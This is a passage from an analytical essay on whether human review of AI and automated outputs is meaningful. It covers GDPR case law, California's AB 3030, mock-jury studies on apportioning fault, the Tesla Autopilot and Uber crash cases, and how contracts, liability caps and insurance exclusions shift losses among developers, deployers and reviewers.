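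The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Under these guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

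In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company might have had to answer for the automated part, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank's decision would not have been automated if an employee had signed the refusal.

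The ruling matters for liability because the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. A company that supplies fraud-risk scores to a benefits office could therefore be responsible under Article 22 even though an official signs every refusal. The claimant would need evidence that officials relied heavily on the scores. A low override rate would help, because the test is how much the scores influenced decisions, not whether they were accurate. But if officials reached the same results independently, the office could answer that they had not relied on the scores.

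Article 22 would not help the patient who received the wrong dose, since a mistranslated letter is not a decision about her.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard than authority to intervene. It defines oversight as meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of decisions. It also recommends that organisations presume a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. That definition is sensible as a design standard but harder to apply to a single case, because a claimant can more easily show that an official had two minutes and no access to the file than that officials as a group failed to improve the results.

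### Laws that accept any review

Some laws attach benefits to a human review without setting a standard for its quality. When health providers use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires them to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

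The law sets no minimum review time and does not require the provider to record what they checked. A doctor who misses an error, as most did in Biro and colleagues' experiment, can still send the message without the disclaimer, which gives the patient less reason to question it. Green warned that human review can give similar false reassurance in government.

The exemption still has a purpose. Patients may ignore a disclaimer that appears on everything, and a doctor who has properly checked a message should not have to describe it as unreviewed. California could keep the exemption but require clinics to test a sample of approved messages each year. Alternatively, every message could say that AI drafted it and name the doctor who approved it.

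The wording also has an odd result for translation. If a California hospital used generative AI to translate a discharge letter, a freelance translator's approval would probably not remove the need for the disclaimer, because a translator is not a licensed health care provider. A doctor's approval could remove it, even if the doctor did not read Polish well enough to notice the doubled dose.

### What real review requires

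*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other systems support its argument that inattentive reviewers are only part of the problem.

| System | What reviewers could check the output against | What discouraged disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx | The patient's file, which doctors reportedly did not open | Scorecards that tracked speed |
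| Foreclosure affidavits | The loan records, which signers often did not read | The number of documents |
| Polish profiling | An interview, but no measure of the right profile | Having to give reasons |
| VioGén | The woman's account and other police evidence | No power to lower a rating |
| Allegheny County | The caller's allegation and county records | A supervisor's approval for some decisions |

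Human review means more when reviewers have something to check the output against. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with an allegation that the software had not considered. Polish clerks met the person concerned, but could not use the interview to test a profile designed to fill a quota. More time would have helped Cigna's doctors much more than the clerks, because the doctors had files they could open.

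Human approval is real only if the reviewer has time to check the work. An organisation can test this before anyone signs by timing a competent person doing the check properly. If that takes five minutes and the target allows one, managers know in advance that most approvals will be a formality.

*Freedom to disagree.* A small obstacle to disagreeing does not necessarily prevent real review. Allegheny's staff rejected scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Where reviewers have to explain disagreement, an organisation could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing and disagreeing are equally likely to need an explanation. This would add little work.

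Human approval is more likely to be real when someone looks for the errors reviewers miss. Cigna counted how many cases its doctors cleared, so they knew it valued volume, and their mistakes surfaced only if patients appealed. The hospital that sent the Polish letter could ask a second translator to recheck 20 approved letters a month. It could also add drafts with known errors to those awaiting approval, but it would have to intercept them before they reached a patient.

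## Who pays in practice under verdicts, contracts and insurance

Even a well-tested review will let some errors through, and the people those errors harm may sue. A court can then divide the fault among the developer, the deployer and the reviewer, but contracts, insurance and a defendant's inability to pay may change who pays. In the United States, juries usually decide each party's share of the fault, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge cases involving AI.

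### Blame that cannot stay with the AI

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November 2026 experiment, 199 American adults acted as jurors online. Each judged two of these four cases:

- scammers cloned a voice and faked a kidnapping;
- a man with kidney problems followed an AI-written weight-loss plan that a friend had given him;
- an author's manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system;
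- an AI system deleted business files whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. The experiment did not separate deployers from developers, because two companies can usually settle their shares by contract.

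In the second round, participants assigned an average of 64% of the fault to the man who followed the diet plan and 41% to the owner of the deleted files. In the first round, 36% of participants had blamed the AI system in at least one case, leaving 97 answers with fault to reassign. In 71 of these (73%), the participant raised the share of the user, the victim or both, so the deployer did not absorb all of the AI's share.

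One participant originally assigned 10% of the fault to the manuscript's author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer be blamed, the participant assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the editor. The deployer's share fell even though there was one fewer party to blame. American courts usually deduct the victim's share of the fault from compensation, so if the author had lost $1 million, the increase in the author's share would have cut the compensation by $150,000.

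The 73% figure exaggerates the problem, because everyone else's percentage rises when a participant removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion. American courts often reallocate an insolvent defendant's share in the same way. The victim or user received more than a proportional share of the blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%), which is better evidence of a bias in the deployer's favour. Some of those shifts may still have been fair, because the researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. But about three-quarters of the answers that blamed the AI concerned the other two cases, where the deployer did contribute.

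None of the four cases involved a professional who approved a machine's draft, and the participants decided without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. The experiment therefore only indirectly supports the prediction that jurors who cannot blame a translation system will blame the translator.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. In the manuscript example, if the editor had no money and each defendant paid only its own share, the author would receive $300,000 from the deployer. Under the proposal, the author could recover $750,000 from the deployer. But the proposal would not restore the $150,000 that the author lost because the author's share of the blame rose. In 23 of the 97 answers, only the victim's share rose.

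One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers explained different liability rules to participants and showed them how the fault percentages they chose would change the payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who could be made to pay, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned only rules without such thresholds. That is reassuring, although a real jury would see an injured person in court. A deployer that was 1% at fault might still have to pay for a user who was 99% at fault. Nevada and Oregon already allow this in some pollution cases, although they generally limit negligence defendants to their own shares.

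### Radiologists who overrule an AI system

In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for a missed brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

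When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to one-third when participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A developer that publishes its system's error rates therefore gives reviewers evidence they can use in their defence.

Verdicts also depended on when the radiologist read the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist rejected its finding, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Reading the scan first may make radiologists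 more accurate, but this experiment measured only the effect on participants' verdicts.

Doctors judge their colleagues in a similar way. This matters in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 248 German doctors and 2,560 American and German laypeople to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose on a seven-point scale of reasonableness. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the German doctors rated accepting the advice 6.03 on average and rejecting it 5.31. American laypeople gave 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings.

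These differences are modest, and even the doctor who rejected standard advice scored above the middle of the scale. But a reviewer who expects such judgements has a reason to agree with the AI when unsure. Agreeing with the AI is not a complete defence, since half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake.

### Benavides v. Tesla

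A jury has divided fault between a human supervisor and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He was looking for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

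In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. According to DW, Tesla owed its share of those losses, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

McGee's share came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. According to CBT News, he had already settled with the victims. They could therefore recover only the settlement amount from him, and Tesla did not have to make up the difference.

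The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association joined, replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It adds that a system that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for no reason and cause a collision.

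Two of these features have equivalents in document review that would cost little to build. A translation system could refuse to translate dosage instructions if its developer had not tested it on them, and it could warn a hospital when a translator approves a two-page letter after eight seconds. Neither feature would create a risk like sudden braking, so a developer would find it harder to justify leaving them out.

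In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards when someone else was mainly to blame. If the appeal court removes only the punitive damages, Tesla will owe $43 million instead of $243 million. A claimant in a case where a reviewer approved an AI error could not count on punitive damages, because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

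### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that Elish uses as an example of the moral crumple zone killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. One prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

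Federal investigators accepted parts of both arguments. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency.

### Why driving is an imperfect comparison

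Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and Vasquez looked up about one second before it. A translator who is unsure about a dose can stop, reread the English letter and call the hospital, so it is fairer to blame a translator with enough time than a driver who has to react at once.

Other differences favour the reviewer. A driver can see a pedestrian by looking ahead, but a benefits official cannot tell from a fraud-risk score what the right score would have been. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, so he did more than fail to correct the machine. The jury's 67% to 33% split is therefore a poor guide to what a reviewer should pay.

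Drivers are also more likely to have insurance, because most American states require it. A freelance translator in England can work without any.

### Terms that make users responsible for checking

Most disputes between a developer and its customers start from the contract, which often requires the customer to check the output. AI coding tools are a well-documented example. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four such tools with 18 policy documents from seven providers. It also cites an earlier study by Treude of nine tools, which found that providers gave users rights to the output but made them responsible for its correctness, however much of the work the AI had done alone.

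Farrag and Saber found no feature described in the documentation that would record whether users had carried out the checks required of them. A platform may record that someone approved a change to a program, but that does not prove the person understood it. Before a change becomes part of the main program, two of the four tools require a person to act, one lets an AI agent approve changes below a chosen level of risk, and one only advises a check.

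The terms for one tool, Cursor, make users responsible for evaluating every suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates them itself and records an approval. A customer could therefore pay a company for automated checking and still be responsible to it for errors the checker missed. Such terms do not bind an injured third party, but they can defeat the customer's own claim against the company.

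### Sign-off clauses, caps and indemnities

Business customers with bargaining power can negotiate a more even division of liability. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's advice on contracts for AI-assisted work, recommends making the supplier responsible for delivering work that meets the specification. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplied, any changes it made later and any decision it made without an agreed review. Ordinary defects could fall under a general cap on the supplier's liability, with higher caps for risks such as data breaches.

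If a contract excludes the supplier's liability when the customer skips an agreed review, the customer has a strong reason to arrange one. The wording determines whether that review is a real check. A hospital can meet a requirement for "human approval" with a two-second click. If the contract instead requires a translator to compare every dose with the source, the hospital has to pay for that work, and both sides know what evidence to keep. The supplier should also have to show that the missing review could have caught the error. Otherwise it could escape liability for a fault that no reviewer would have found.

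Agencies can pass the same risk to post-editors through an indemnity, but they can collect only what the post-editor's savings and insurance will cover.

### How a cap or an insolvent translator moves £1 million

Suppose the wrong dose leaves the patient with a permanent disability, and an English court values her loss at £1 million. It assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the translator. She recovers everything from the hospital, which then claims contribution from the other two. The table shows who finally bears the loss. If the translator cannot pay in full, the other two share the shortfall in proportion to their responsibility, unless the cap prevents it.

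| Situation | Developer | Hospital | Translator | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay and no cap applies | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 | £0 |
| The hospital can recover at most £50,000 from the developer | £50,000 | £750,000 | £200,000 | £0 |
| The translator has only £20,000 | £612,500 | £367,500 | £20,000 | £0 |
| The cap applies and the translator has only £20,000 | £50,000 | £930,000 | £20,000 | £0 |
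| The translator has only £20,000 and each defendant pays only its own share | £500,000 | £300,000 | £20,000 | £180,000 |

The last row describes the rule in some American states, not in England.

The cap has a much larger effect than the translator's lack of money. It shifts £450,000 of liability from the developer to the hospital, although the court considered the developer most at fault. The hospital could argue that a cap in the developer's standard terms is unreasonable, but it would be in a stronger position had it negotiated a higher cap before buying the system.

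Whom the patient sues can also change how the loss is divided. She never agreed to the cap, so if the developer owed her a duty of care, she could recover the whole £1 million from it. The developer could then claim £300,000 from the hospital and £200,000 from the translator, and would bear £500,000 itself. To avoid this, a developer may ask for both a cap and an indemnity that requires the hospital to reimburse it for patients' claims.

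### Insurance for reviewers

Professional indemnity insurance pays claims that arise from a professional's mistakes, up to a limit. If the translator had a policy with a £250,000 limit, the insurer could pay the translator's £200,000 share, minus any excess, and the developer and the hospital would have no shortfall to cover. These policies normally cover only claims made while they are in force, so a translator who cancels on retiring may have no cover for a claim about a letter approved years earlier.

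An exclusion for AI can remove this protection. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could exclude every post-editing job, even if the translator had checked the draft carefully. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage that a business causes, so those exclusions may matter more to deployers than to individual reviewers.

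The third row of the table shows how the loss would be divided if the translator's policy had an AI exclusion and they had only £20,000 of their own. The developer would pay £112,500 more than if the policy had applied, and the hospital £67,500 more. Before hiring a post-editor, a hospital should therefore ask to see the exclusions in their policy as well as its limit.

*Questions about review.* Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British business buying insurance must give the insurer a fair account of the risk. An insurer can ask which work involves AI, who checks it and what records they keep, and a wrong answer can reduce what it pays on a claim. Suppose a translator says they compare every number with the source, but they only read the translation. If the insurer would have charged £400 a year instead of £200 had it known, it may pay only half of a £200,000 claim. If it would have refused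 to insure them, it may pay nothing.

An insurer could go further and make the comparison a condition of cover. This would encourage translators to do it, but if a translator ignored the condition, the insurer might refuse to pay the patient, even though her claim against the translator would be especially strong. The insurer could instead inspect a sample of each translator's work and raise the premium for those who skip checks, which would preserve the incentive without removing the patient's protection.

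Solicitors' clients in England already have more protection. The solicitors' regulator requires firms to carry at least £2 million of cover per claim, or £3 million for most incorporated firms, and restricts what the insurer may exclude. The insurer cannot refuse to pay a client even if the firm gave a misleading account of its work. A client harmed by a solicitor's unchecked AI draft is therefore much more likely to collect damages than a patient whose only solvent defendant is a freelance translator.
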